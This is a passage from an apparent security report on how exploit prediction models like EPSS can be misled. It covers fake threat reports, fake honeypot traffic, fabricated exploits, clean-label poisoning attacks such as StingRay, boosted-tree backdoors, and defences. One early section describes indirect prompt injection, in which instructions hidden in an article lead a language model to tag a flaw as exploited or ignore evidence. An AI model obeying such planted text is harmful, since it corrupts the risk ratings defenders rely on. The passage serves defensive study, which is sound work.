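Such claims have been easy to write for years. In 2021 Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on security text and used it to write false threat reports. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* reports that professional threat hunters were as likely to accept the fakes as the genuine reports. The researchers also fed fakes into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about attacks, which then returned wrong answers. The experiment did not involve an exploit prediction model, and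 a fake report can affect such a model only if it appears in a source the model uses. Where a vendor selects the sites, as Tenable does, getting a fake report published on one of them is probably harder than writing it.

A text can mislead a model without containing an obvious lie. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), Yong Xie and colleagues attacked models that predicted share prices from tweets. They added a copy of a real tweet with a slight change of wording that people would read the same way. This changed the models' predictions and caused losses in simulated trading. The attack relied on quirks in how the models processed words, whereas a false threat report would also mislead a careful human reader.

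Language models add another weakness, because they receive their task and the document they are reading as a single stream of text. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in the document, which is called indirect prompt injection. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat followed instructions planted in a web page. In an article about a vulnerability, an attacker could hide an instruction to tag the flaw as exploited, or to ignore evidence that it is.

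The second instruction would let outsiders lower a rating by publishing text, which they otherwise cannot do. Its effect depends on how the vendor combines its sources. If the model reads each article separately and one credible report is enough to set the tag, a planted instruction can add a false tag but cannot remove one that another article supports. If the model reads all the articles together before setting the tag, a single planted sentence could affect how it treats the other articles.

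## False evidence of exploitation

EPSS gets its evidence of exploitation from sensors that record attack traffic rather than from news reports, but those records can also be false. In the clearest case, a mistaken write-up on GitHub led CISA to add a non-existent flaw to its KEV list. Nobody seems to have planned it, and in 2023 the EPSS developers had no evidence that anyone had manipulated their data. But anyone can send traffic to a sensor on the open internet, so someone could create false evidence on purpose.

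### From a packet to a label

A sighting becomes a label in five steps:

1. Someone sends a request to an internet address where a honeypot or an intrusion-detection system is listening.
2. The system compares the request with its signatures, which are patterns that detection engineers have written for known attacks.
3. If a signature matches, the partner that runs the system reports the CVE attached to that signature, with the date.
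4. The EPSS developers merge all the partners' reports into one yes-or-no value per CVE per day.
5. They train the next model on about a year of these values.

Version 3 of EPSS took its labels from Fortinet, GreyNoise, the Shadowserver Foundation and AlienVault, a threat-intelligence platform. Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* adds Cisco, F5 and Efflux, and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) also lists Cyentia itself. There are probably fewer separate sensor networks than listed sources, because F5 Labs gets its raw data from Efflux's sensors. F5 Labs matches that data to CVEs with "relatively simple signatures" for web requests.

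The partners' names and the final scores are public, but the labels that EPSS trains on are not, so outsiders cannot check them. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that several commercial partners asked it not to share their data. Some similar evidence is public. For example, the vulnerability database GCVE carries a Shadowserver entry that marks CVE-2023-5074, a flaw in D-Link's network management software, as exploited and cites honeypot connections.

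According to the same FAQ, which dates from version 3, EPSS uses exploitation data only for training, not as an input to the daily scores. This is partly because a score that reacted to every sighting would reveal data that the partners sell. Fake attack traffic therefore cannot directly raise a CVE's score the next day. It can take effect only when the developers train a new model, and only if it falls within the period they train on. Empirical Security's Global Model may react faster, since it uses past sightings as inputs.

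### What a matching signature proves

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* counts a failed attack as exploitation, and Jacobs and colleagues count an attempt even if the target does not have the flaw. This definition is sensible for a forecast, because an attack that fails against a honeypot may succeed against a real server. But it also lets someone create a sighting of exploitation without finding a vulnerable machine or writing a working exploit.

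CERT/CC (2022) criticised version 2 of EPSS for describing its forecasts as the probability of exploitation "in the wild". CERT/CC said that in practice the phrase meant a signature had triggered on a network that shared data with Fortinet or AlienVault. Only about 10% of CVEs had a signature.

The shortage of signatures limits false labels as well as true ones. If 10% of CVEs still had signatures at the end of 2022, that was about 19,200 of 192,035, and EPSS's partners had already recorded attempts against 12,243 CVEs. Fake traffic could then have produced a first recorded attempt for only about 7,000 more. This estimate is rough, partly because version 3 added sensor partners after CERT/CC wrote its critique. An attacker might also raise that number by publishing a PoC that leads a detection engineer to write a new signature.

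Harmless scans can match signatures too. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS* quotes CISA's rule that scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count as active exploitation for the KEV list. The guide notes that scanning would probably trigger a detection that EPSS counts. F5 Labs says Efflux's logs contain "a good deal of benign scanning traffic" but does not give a percentage.

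### A Cisco exploit that could not work

The broken exploit that h0wdy found in GreyNoise's traffic data in July 2025 was a web request aimed at CVE-2025-20188, a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software that lets outsiders upload files and run commands. The flaw is partly due to a fixed login token built into the software. The request contained a matching token, which is one of the criteria in a detection rule for this attack.

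The rest of the request was wrong. It went to a different upload address from the one in the public exploit by the security company Horizon3. The file it tried to upload began like a Linux script but contained Cisco configuration commands for creating an administrator account, along with a comment naming the CVE. Horizon3 confirmed to GreyNoise that the file would never have reached the device's storage, and that the script would not have worked even if it had.

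h0wdy and hrbrmstr present the request as an example of AI-written exploit code, but they infer this from its mistakes. The wrong address appears in an extract of Cisco's code in Horizon3's write-up, so a careless person could have copied it as easily as a language model.

A signature that checked only for the token would have matched this request, but one that also checked the address would not have. GreyNoise does not report whether its systems counted the request as an attack on the CVE. If they did, the label would be correct under the EPSS definition, because someone apparently tried to exploit the flaw, but it would be poor evidence that attackers had a working exploit.

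Broken exploits can also corrupt detection signatures. h0wdy and hrbrmstr warn that an engineer who trusts a fake PoC may write a rule that misses the real attack. If people run the fake, the rule will detect those attempts. One fake repository would then affect both the model's input for published exploit code and the exploitation label, and the model would learn that such code predicts attacks.

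### A D-Link flaw that did not exist

A similar case occurred in 2022. In April a GitHub user reported that D-Link's DIR-816L home router would run commands sent to one of its web pages, and MITRE assigned the report CVE-2022-28958. In September Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that it had captured attempts to exploit this and three other D-Link flaws to spread MooBot, malware that takes over network devices. CISA added the CVE to its KEV list a couple of days later, on 8 September.

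VulnCheck then bought one of the routers and tested it. Baines explains in *Moobot Uses a Fake Vulnerability* that the GitHub user had mistaken a function that saves a setting for one that runs a command. The user's PoC also sent its request to the wrong page. MooBot's developers copied that mistake and added errors of their own, so their exploit could not work either.

Baines looked for other signs of attacks. An attempt that used the page named in the CVE would have left a trace in the router's settings, but none of the more than 6,000 routers that VulnCheck checked over the internet had one. GreyNoise's honeypots had recorded no requests to that page.

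VulnCheck sent its findings to MITRE and CISA in October 2022. CISA (2023) removed the CVE from the KEV list on 1 December 2023, almost 15 months after adding it, citing "insufficient evidence". The CVE list now marks the CVE as rejected, and GreyNoise has withdrawn its detection tag for it.

The captured traffic and the malware were real, but apparently nobody had checked whether the flaw existed before CISA listed it. Version 3 of EPSS used KEV membership as an input, so it probably received a false signal about this CVE for its first nine months. It is unclear whether any partner also reported MooBot's requests as exploitation, which would have turned them into a label.

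Labels can also be wrong when one vulnerability has several CVE numbers. During the investigation, Baines found five CVE numbers for a single login bypass in D-Link routers. If a signature for that bypass reports only one of the numbers, an attack is recorded as exploitation of that CVE but not of the other four, which describe the same flaw.

### Sending false traffic on purpose

Neither the Cisco request nor the D-Link case looks like deliberate poisoning. That is only weak reassurance, because sensors record the request but not the sender's intentions, so a fake attack meant to mislead a model can look exactly like a real attack that failed.

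EPSS also takes account of how many days a CVE was under attack, so a single request would carry little weight. The version 3 data contains 6.4 million sightings, each a combination of one CVE and one date, or about 520 per exploited CVE over six and a half years. Suppose someone sent fake attacks against 30 decoys every day for a year, and the sensors detected them all:

30 × 365 = 10,950 false sightings

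That is about 1.1% of an average year's total. The EPSS developers could easily miss such a small change, even though it might supply all the evidence of exploitation for the 30 decoys.

A sudden burst of attacks on an old flaw is also weak evidence of manipulation, because attack patterns vary widely. Cyentia Institute's 2024 report compares five CVEs whose activity in 2023 ranged from a brief, sparse episode to a constant stream. The number of CVEs under attack also varied from month to month, sometimes because of problems with the data.

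Recognising honeypots is more useful for hiding attacks than for faking them. An attacker can create a false sighting by sending requests to many addresses without knowing which ones are sensors. An intruder who wants to go undetected has to avoid the sensors, and can sometimes spot a honeypot because it imitates real software imperfectly. Intrusion-detection systems on ordinary company networks are harder to avoid, and Jacobs and colleagues say Fortinet alone manages tens of thousands of them.

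Open feeds let people submit false evidence without sending any traffic. On AlienVault's Open Threat Exchange (OTX), community members publish collections of evidence about an attack, called "pulses", and can link them to CVEs. Akhoundali and colleagues manually checked the pulses for CVEs that had an exploit on GitHub and found 14 exploited CVEs that were missing from the KEV lists in August 2025. OTX can therefore fill gaps in those lists, but this finding does not measure how often pulses are wrong. A false pulse might not affect EPSS, because Jacobs and colleagues describe AlienVault's contribution to the model as sensor detections.

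### An experiment with blacklists

The closest experiment to false sensor evidence is the data-breach part of the 2018 StingRay study. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt a model that predicts which organisations will suffer a breach. It was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The data covered 2,292 organisations, 382 of which had a breach in Verizon's reports. The model used 74 features, including signs of badly configured networks and each organisation's history of having internet addresses blacklisted for malicious activity.

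The simulated attacker plans to break into one organisation and expects that organisation's addresses to end up on blacklists. To stop the model from treating this as a warning, the attacker makes similar blacklist records appear for organisations with no reported breach. The model trains on those records and learns to treat them as harmless.

Suciu and colleagues simulated 2,002 attacks, each of which could alter the records of up to 50 organisations. In one scenario, the attacker had compromised a blacklist and could change its records for many organisations. In the other, the attacker had broken into a few organisations and could damage their reputation on every blacklist. Attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could change few of the features that track activity over time, and 63% when the attacker could change more of them. The lower rate apparently applies to the attacker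 who had compromised a single blacklist and could not alter the others.

The attacks were also hard to notice because the model kept 98% of its normal performance on average. One defence trained separate models on data from different time periods and used their votes to identify suspicious training examples. It corrected 55% of the wrong predictions but reduced performance to 91% of normal.

Blacklists resemble EPSS's sensor feeds because both record bad behaviour seen by outside observers, and an outsider can create a record by misbehaving where an observer will notice. However, the breach model used the blacklist records as features. Its labels came from Verizon, and the attacker did not change them. The experiment therefore shows that false reports of malicious activity can mislead a model, but it does not measure the effect of false labels.

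The low success rate against a single blacklist may not apply to EPSS either. The breach model could still use features that the attacker had not changed, whereas in EPSS one deceived partner is enough to create a false label.

### What human review adds

A person reviews the evidence of exploitation before a vulnerability is added to a KEV list. The table compares these lists with EPSS's labels. Empirical Security produced the EPSS count from its own data, and the other two counts date from February 2026.

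| | EPSS labels | CISA's KEV list | VulnCheck's KEV list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of CVEs | More than 18,000 | 1,513 | 4,599 |
| Evidence | Mainly signature matches | Credible reports of attacks or attempts, excluding scans | Many sources, including Shadowserver and CISA |
| Human review of each CVE | None in EPSS's daily process | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | A value for every day | The date of listing | The date of listing |

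Review should remove many scans and mistaken matches, but it takes time. Akhoundali and colleagues note that CISA normally updates its list only on US working days, which can delay an entry by two or three days over a weekend. CISA added only one CVE in their data on a Sunday.

CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities can lag behind attacks and still include a vulnerability before its EPSS score rises. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* reports that 21 vulnerabilities in its sample drew enough attention to raise their EPSS scores only after CISA had listed them. This result covers when scores rose, not when sensors detected attacks, so the sensors may have detected some of those attacks earlier.

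The lists are not fully independent of the sensors, either. VulnCheck's list includes flaws that Shadowserver detected, and Shadowserver also supplies data to EPSS. If a CVE appears in both VulnCheck's list and the EPSS data, the evidence may come from the same honeypot, which weakens any defence that relies on agreement between sources.

KEV lists would also be poor replacements for sensor labels, because they do not record when attacks stop. Cyentia Institute found almost 100 CVEs on CISA's list that attackers had targeted in the past but that EPSS's partners did not see under attack in September 2023. A bigger problem is that CISA's list omits more than 16,000 CVEs on which sensors had recorded attacks. Accepting only listed CVEs as exploited would remove some false labels, but it would also mark all of those CVEs as unexploited.

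## Poisoning the training data

Faking attack traffic corrupts the labels a model learns from. Researchers who tried to poison exploit prediction models instead left every label correct and changed the signals of CVEs already in the training set. The best-known attack of this kind, which Suciu and colleagues published in 2018, seldom worked. A repeat in 2021, with more data and a larger budget for the attacker, made the model misclassify its target more than half the time. Neither test used boosted trees, the type of model behind EPSS, but recent experiments on malware data suggest that attackers can poison those too.

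### Correct labels, false features

An attacker can add examples to a spam filter's training set by sending emails, or to a malware detector's by uploading apps. An exploit prediction model trains on published CVEs, and the experiments assume that an attacker cannot add any. They also assume that the attacker cannot choose the labels, because a label depends on whether an exploit or an attack exists, not on what people post about the flaw.

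An attacker can still poison the features by posting alarming messages about a flaw that nobody exploits. The flaw then enters the training set with misleading signals and a correct label. Machine-learning researchers call this clean-label poisoning, and checking the labels for errors won't reveal it.

Both assumptions are slightly too strict for current models, because a real attacker might get a dubious CVE published or fake a sighting of exploitation.

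### How a weight falls

A small example with invented numbers shows how false features can mislead a model trained only on correct labels. Suppose the model's one input is whether any post about a CVE contains the word "weaponised". The attacker has an exploit for a flaw whose posts contain that word. To make the word look harmless, the attacker uses it in posts about 140 other flaws that nobody exploits.

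| Training set | CVEs with the word | Exploited | CVEs without the word | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fake posts | 100 | 40 | 900 | 10 |
| After the fake posts | 240 | 40 | 760 | 10 |

If the model converts its total into a probability with the same formula as EPSS, the best-fitting weight for the word is

weight = ln(odds of exploitation with the word / odds without it)

The log odds ratio is ln((40/60) / (10/890)) ≈ 4.08 before the attack and ln((40/200) / (10/750)) ≈ 2.71 afterwards. The estimated chance of exploitation for a CVE with the word falls from 40% to about 17%. A team that patches everything above 20% would skip the attacker's flaw, even though the attacker never posted about it.

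The weight applies to every CVE with the word, so the 40 exploited CVEs in the training set also drop to 17%. The developers would probably notice that the model had become worse.

Other inputs can also keep the target on the patching list. Suppose the model has a second input for Metasploit modules, which adds 1.5 to the total both before and after the attack. A target with a module would fall from about 75% to 47% and stay on the list. An outsider cannot easily make Metasploit modules look harmless, because that would require modules for many flaws that nobody exploits.

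### Three ways to flood Twitter

In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) built a detector that used tweets to identify exploited flaws. They collected tweets for a year from February 2014 and found 287,717 that named a CVE. Removing older flaws left 5,865 CVEs. Signatures from the security company Symantec showed real-world exploitation of 77 of them, or 1.3%.

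The detector was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and predicts exploitation if the total is above a cut-off. Geometrically, each CVE is a point in space, with a flat boundary between the exploited and unexploited ones. The training algorithm looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and a setting controls how heavily it penalises CVEs on the wrong side.

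Twitter supplied 43 of the 67 features: 31 words and 12 statistics, such as the number of tweets and the average age of the accounts. The other 24 came from CVSS and vulnerability databases. The tweets were useful. When set to an efficiency of 45%, the detector recognised exploited flaws a median of two days before Symantec's first signature or detection. The efficiency of a rule based on CVSS scores alone stayed below 9%.

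The researchers then simulated three attackers, each with a large supply of fake accounts. None of them could delete other people's tweets.

| Attacker | Knowledge | What the attacker fakes | Efficiency under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blabbering | None of the features or labels | Tweets that pair random CVEs with random security words | At least 50%, even after a million fake tweets |
| Word copycat | The features and the labels | The words and the number of tweets about each CVE | Falls towards 30% |
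| Full copycat | The features and the labels | The same, plus account statistics such as follower counts | About 20% after more than 300,000 fake tweets |

Both copycats repeatedly pick one exploited and one unexploited CVE at random and post tweets until the two CVEs look almost the same on Twitter. The full copycat can imitate nearly every Twitter feature, except an account's creation date and whether Twitter has verified it.

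Even against the full copycat, the detector was more than twice as efficient as the CVSS rule. Sabottke and colleagues credit this to the features from outside Twitter. But they report only efficiency (which they call precision) for the attacks, not coverage. A detector can stay fairly efficient while missing most exploited flaws, so the results do not show how many dangerous flaws a team would have left unpatched.

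The results also do not isolate the effect of poisoning. The researchers added fake tweets to both the training and test data, so part of the loss came from signal spoofing.

Twitter accounts were cheap. In February 2015 one website offered about 15,000 of them at $17 per thousand, or $255 in total. If each account sent 20 to 50 tweets, together they could have sent 300,000 to 750,000. However, the full copycat would have needed more fake tweets than the 287,717 real ones the researchers had collected all year. A developer who plotted tweets per day would have had a good chance of noticing the attack.

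The test was also unrealistic because Sabottke and colleagues divided their CVEs into training and test sets at random rather than by date. Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data*, point out that this lets a model learn from flaws disclosed after the ones it has to predict. Sabottke and colleagues acknowledged the problem and explained that they had only a year of data, too little to split by date. In practice, an attacker has to poison the data before the model trains, often without knowing which later flaw they will need to hide.

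### StingRay, step by step

A copycat makes the whole detector worse, which gives the developers a reason to investigate. StingRay tries to change the prediction for one CVE and leave the rest alone. In the exploit prediction test, the attacker has an exploit for a known flaw and wants the model to predict that the flaw will not be exploited. The attack has six steps:

1. The attacker trains a practice copy of the model and confirms that it flags the target.
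2. The attacker searches the training set for a CVE that has no known exploit, resembles the target (perhaps because it affects the same product) and has few tweets.
3. The attacker drafts tweets about that CVE that copy some of the target's Twitter features, especially its vocabulary.
4. The attacker measures how the altered CVE affects the practice copy and discards it if the side effects are too large.
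5. The attacker retrains the practice copy with the altered CVEs that passed. If the copy still flags the target, the attacker goes back to step 2.
6. Once the practice copy misses the target and still performs well overall, the attacker posts the tweets and waits for the real model to retrain.

Each altered CVE gets a different random selection of the target's features. None of them looks much like the target, but together they train the model to associate the target's features with unexploited flaws. The tweets can be crude because the model uses single words as features, so a string of keywords affects it as much as a proper sentence.

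Suciu and colleagues rebuilt the Twitter detector with 4,140 CVEs and 72 features. They labelled each CVE by whether a PoC was public, which was true of 268. They trained the model on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model was weak even before the attack, with an F1 score of 0.40. They then simulated 1,932 attacks without posting anything on Twitter.

StingRay succeeded in 6% of the attacks, or about 116. It altered seven CVEs on average. The model's overall performance stayed the same, so the developers could not have used it to detect the attacks that worked.

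The researchers attribute the low success rate to the features that the attacker could not change. Even if the model learned to ignore the target's vocabulary, it could still use the target's CVSS metrics and database entries. The attacker then had to alter more CVEs to push the total below the cut-off. If the training set contained few flaws similar to the target, the attacker reached the limit of 20 CVEs, about 0.8% of the training set, before getting the total that low.

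The same paper's test on Android malware supports this explanation. That detector was also a linear SVM, but the attacker could add new apps to its training set and control all their features. StingRay succeeded half the time. About 40% of the features came from each app's manifest, a file that lists such things as permissions. When the attacker could change only those features, the success rate fell to 32%.

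### A second test with a larger budget

The 6% rate is an upper limit in one respect, because the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but a patient attacker could exceed it by altering more than 20 CVEs. In the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Techniques for Vulnerability Assessments*, Suciu (2021) repeated the attack with up to 500 altered CVEs.

The new data covered 52,551 CVEs and 1.4 million tweets from 2014 to 2019. The labels recorded exploitation in the wild, which Suciu found for 3.6% of the flaws, so they were closer to EPSS's labels than the 2018 PoC labels were. Suciu also split the data by date and retrained the model, again a linear SVM, every six months.

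Suciu ran 289 attacks in each of eight settings. The table combines pairs of settings that differ only in how closely the altered CVEs had to resemble the target.

| CVEs altered | Features copied to each | Attacks that succeeded | Median performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7–8% | 99% of normal |
| 100 | 50 | 10% | 97% of normal |
| 500 | 10 | 23–24% | 95% of normal |
| 500 | 50 | 53–56% | 90% of normal |

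The number of altered CVEs mattered most. With 100 altered CVEs, the success rate stayed close to the 2018 result however many features the attacker copied. With 500 altered CVEs and 50 copied features, the attack succeeded more than half the time. Five hundred CVEs were only about 3% of the smallest training set Suciu used.

The altered CVEs' similarity to the target hardly mattered, which weakens part of the 2018 explanation. Allowing them to be twice as far from the target changed the success rate by at most three percentage points. A shortage of similar flaws would therefore not have protected this model for long.

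The most successful attacks also reduced the model's performance. A 10% loss is large enough for developers to detect if they compare each new model with the last one. But the loss can also have an innocent cause, such as a change in what attackers target, and it does not show which CVE the attacker wanted to hide.

Random noise also did far more damage than in 2015. Suciu measured the area under the curve that plots efficiency against coverage, where a perfect model scores 1. Adding 10,000 random tweets, less than one fake tweet for every five CVEs, cut the score from 0.35 to 0.20. At 10 to 20 tweets per account, the attacker would have needed 500 to 1,000 accounts, which would have cost at most $160 at the 2021 price of $160 per thousand.

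The likely reason is that the new detector recorded only whether at least one tweet about a CVE contained a given word, so a single fake tweet could switch that feature on. The earlier detector counted the tweets that contained each word, and one more tweet usually made little difference to the count. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and measures, but it suggests that a yes-or-no feature is risky when anyone can set it, even if the attacker knows nothing about the model.

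The full copycat did even more harm. It made the Twitter features useless and reduced the detector's performance almost to that of models without Twitter data.

### Three defences that remove suspicious examples

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues tested three methods for finding altered CVEs and removing them from the training data before training the final model.

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a defence from research on spam filters, trains a model with and without each example and discards the example if the model performs clearly worse with it. This can stop an attack that aims to cause as many errors as possible. The StingRay attack runs its own check for such damage and discards any altered CVE that causes too much, so RONI has little to detect.

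The researchers also designed a targeted version, tRONI, which measures a training example's effect on one prediction. It starts from a CVE that the model is known to have misjudged and finds small samples of the training data that produce models that judge it correctly. It then adds one suspicious example to each sample and retrains. If too many of the new models get the CVE wrong, tRONI rejects the example. It then repeats the search with a stricter limit.

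The Micromodels defence from the data-breach experiment trains models on data from different time periods and has them vote on each training example. It relies on attacks being short, so that most of the models are trained on unpoisoned data.

| Defence | Successful attacks corrected | Model's performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| RONI | 0% | 97% of normal |
| tRONI | 40% | 67% of normal |
| Micromodels | 0% | 33% of normal |

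Only tRONI corrected any attacks, but it lowered the model's F1 score from about 0.40 to about 0.27 for everyone. StingRay succeeded 6% of the time, so tRONI would have corrected the predictions for two or three targets in every hundred attacks. It also works only if developers already know which prediction was wrong. They could use it to investigate after an attack on a flaw that the model had missed, but not to prevent the first miss.

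tRONI succeeded partly because the attacker could alter only a few CVEs, so each one needed a fairly large effect, which made it easier to find. An attacker who knew about tRONI could use more CVEs with smaller effects. The developers could respond by setting a stricter limit on those effects, but they would then reject more legitimate examples.

Micromodels found the altered CVEs, but it also marked many CVEs that really had exploits as suspicious, and without them the model could not learn what an exploited flaw looks like. This probably happened because positive examples were scarce. The training set contained only about 160 CVEs with exploits, so a model trained on one period had few to learn from and would tend to vote against the rest. Micromodels reduced performance much less on the breach data, which had a higher share of positive examples.

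These results cover attacks with at most 20 altered CVEs. Suciu's thesis does not test the three defences against the 500-CVE attack, where they would probably have more to detect because that attack does more damage.

The thesis instead suggests accepting tweets only from users with a good record of posting about exploited flaws. A detector trained on the best 10% of users, about 13,900 accounts, scored 0.32, while one trained on all users scored 0.31. In 2015, Sabottke and colleagues found much the same with the best 20% of users. Both tests used clean data, so they show that developers can ignore most users without hurting performance, but not how well the restriction would hold against someone who hijacked a trusted account or slowly built up a good record.

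### Poisoned boosted trees

No one seems to have published an experiment on poisoning boosted trees that predict exploitation. The closest evidence comes from malware detection. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) attacked models built with LightGBM, a program for training boosted trees.

Their attack plants a backdoor. The attacker chooses a trigger, a fixed combination of values for a few features, and adds it to some harmless programs in the training set. These programs are still correctly labelled as harmless, so the model learns that anything with the trigger is harmless. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware. Unlike StingRay, which does not modify its target, a backdoor works only if the attacker can also change the target.

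On data from 2018, the trigger used 17 of 2,381 features, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data. With the best triggers, the poisoned model missed 98% to 99% of the malware that a clean model would have caught. It was still about 98% accurate on ordinary programs, so its overall accuracy did not reveal the poisoning.

Those results depended on which harmless programs the attacker altered. Programs that already resembled malware worked best. On a newer dataset from 2024, the two strongest triggers succeeded 99% of the time with such programs but only about 15% of the time with randomly chosen ones.

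Filtering out unusual examples stopped some triggers and missed others. In the 2018 data, a standard outlier filter called Isolation Forest found nearly all the poison from the two most successful triggers, which used rare or uninformative values. When Utomo and colleagues instead chose trigger values that often occur together in harmless programs, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time and the filter found none of the poison.

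A similar backdoor in an exploit prediction model would combine data poisoning with signal spoofing. An attacker would attach an unusual pattern of public signals to many unexploited CVEs, wait for the model to retrain, and then attach the same pattern to the flaw they wanted to hide. This would let outsiders lower a CVE's score by adding signals, which they normally can't do.

Poisoning EPSS would be harder than the malware test. Utomo and colleagues chose their trigger from the most influential features an attacker could plausibly change, and they edited the numbers directly without building working programs. In version 3 of EPSS, outsiders could influence only four inputs. Poisoning 1% of the CVEs that EPSS now scores would also require fake signals for about 3,180 of them.

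Other work suggests that the weakness extends beyond malware data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in models built with XGBoost, another program for boosted trees. One version of their attack left the labels unchanged.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports backdoor success rates close to 100% in most cases, in tests of XGBoost and three neural networks on five datasets. The attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned examples, so the result applies less well to vulnerability prioritisation. Outsiders can seldom remove a true exploitation label, so this type of backdoor could more easily teach a model to give decoys high scores than to overlook a real threat.

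General damage to boosted trees seems to be smaller. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), XGBoost's accuracy averaged 86.2% across 24 datasets with clean data, and 84.0% and 81.4% under two poisoning attacks. Average accuracy is a poor measure of exploit prediction, though, because a model that never predicts exploitation is right about most CVEs.

### From the experiments to EPSS

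The Twitter experiments tested attacks on linear models, and trees could make a targeted attack easier or harder. A linear model has one weight per feature for all CVEs, so an attacker who reduces a word's weight reduces it for every CVE. A path through a decision tree applies only to CVEs that pass the same tests, and in deep trees like those of EPSS version 3, some paths may end in small groups where a few altered CVEs outnumber the unaltered ones. This would help an attacker avoid changing the scores of other CVEs. But if the path tests the vendor or the presence of a Metasploit module, the attacker has to find unexploited CVEs that match the target on those features.

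The 2018 labels also differ from those of EPSS. StingRay's model predicted whether a PoC was public, whereas EPSS predicts attacks and uses published exploit code as an input. An attack that hides a future PoC from StingRay's model might therefore have little effect on EPSS, which would take the PoC into account as soon as it appeared. The labels in Suciu's 2021 thesis avoid this problem, so the thesis is the better guide to EPSS, even though its features still came largely from Twitter.

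The Leiden data suggests how much work it would take to make GitHub popularity, which EPSS has since adopted as an input, look harmless to a model. In that data, 2,012 CVEs have at least 12 interested users. To halve the share of exploited flaws in this group, an attacker would have to add another 2,012 unexploited CVEs to it. That is four times as many as in Suciu's largest attack, although an attacker with a single target would not need to weaken the signal for every CVE.

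Real attackers would also know less than the simulated ones. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), FIRST does not share the data, model or source code of EPSS. Similar secrecy gave strong protection in the Android test. When attackers knew only 20% or 60% of the features, more than three-quarters of their attacks worked on their practice copy, but only 3% and 12%, respectively, worked on the real detector. Nobody has published a test of how well poison prepared on a practice copy of EPSS would work on EPSS itself.

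The attacker also has to guess when the model will next be trained and which inputs it will use. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes EPSS as regularly retrained, but its public launches are more than a year apart. Anyone who began posting poisoned tweets when version 3 launched may have had to wait two years for version 4, and the collection of Twitter data for EPSS had stopped long before then.

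## Telling working exploits from fabricated ones

To keep fabricated exploits out of a model's inputs, developers can sort repositories with an automatic classifier, ask experts to read the code, or run the code against a vulnerable system. All three methods catch fakes that a search for CVE numbers would accept, but none can establish whether attackers will use an exploit, which is what the model has to predict.

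### How fakes weaken honest signals

Fake exploits affect more than the CVEs they name, because they make every PoC weaker evidence. Take an invented set of 100,000 CVEs, of which attackers exploit 2.5%. A PoC exists for 60% of the exploited CVEs and 2% of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance that attackers exploit a CVE with a PoC:

P(exploited | PoC) = (0.025 × 0.60) / (0.025 × 0.60 + 0.975 × 0.02) ≈ 43%

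Now suppose people publish fakes for flaws that nobody attacks, and the 2% rises to 10%. The same formula gives 13%.

| Situation | Exploited CVEs with a PoC | Other CVEs with a PoC | Chance of exploitation, given a PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 1,500 | 1,950 | 43% |
| With fakes | 1,500 | 9,750 | 13% |
| With fakes and a filter | 1,200 | 1,950 | 38% |

If the PoC is the model's only input, the model gives every CVE with a PoC a 43% chance of exploitation until it is retrained. For a team that patches everything above 20%, the list grows from 3,450 CVEs to 11,250. After retraining, the model gives them all 13%, and the team patches none of them, including the 1,500 that attackers exploit. This happens even if nobody targeted those 1,500 or knew which ones they were.

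The last row assumes a filter that accepts 80% of genuine PoCs and 5% of fakes. The filter restores most of the signal's value, but 300 exploited CVEs lose their PoC flag. Accepting a fake wastes patching effort, while rejecting a genuine exploit can hide a dangerous flaw.

The three methods make these errors for different reasons:

| Method | What it examines | Fakes it may accept | Genuine exploits it may reject | Cost |
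|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic classification | The repository's code, files and history | Those that look like typical exploits | Unusual ones | Very low per repository |
| Expert review | Whether the code fits the flaw | Those that would fool a non-specialist | Obscure or badly explained ones | Skilled time for every repository |
| Running the code | What happens to a vulnerable system | Those that imitate success | Those that need a system the tester cannot rebuild | From a few dollars to several hours of work |

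### Sorting repositories automatically

Empirical Security's *Finding New Exploits with A Bespoke Model* describes a classifier that separates exploits from the patches, scanners and other material in repositories that name a CVE. It gives each repository a score between 0 and 1.

The developers looked for traits that distinguish exploit code. Exploit repositories tend to have few commits (saved changes) because their owners rarely update them. Their files also tend to vary little. The latest version of the classifier uses more information about the code, files, commits and repository history than the previous one did.

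At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier finds 81.3% of the repositories that contain exploit code. The company calls this "coverage", though it is a share of repositories, not of exploited CVEs. About 1 in 83 of the repositories above the threshold contains no exploit. These are the company's results for its own product, and the article does not describe the test data. It is also unclear whether EPSS version 5 uses this version of the classifier.

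Missing 18.7% of exploit repositories does not mean missing 18.7% of the CVEs that have an exploit, since another repository for the same CVE may pass. The same logic helps an attacker, because a yes-or-no flag needs only one fake to get through. If each fake had a 5% chance, independently of the others, 20 different fakes for one CVE would succeed with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The error rate of 1 in 83 also depends on how many fakes there are. Out of 83 accepted repositories, 82 are genuine and one is wrong. If people published ten times as many similar non-exploits and the number of genuine exploits stayed the same, the classifier would accept 82 genuine repositories and ten wrong ones:

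10 / (82 + 10) ≈ 11%, or about 1 in 9

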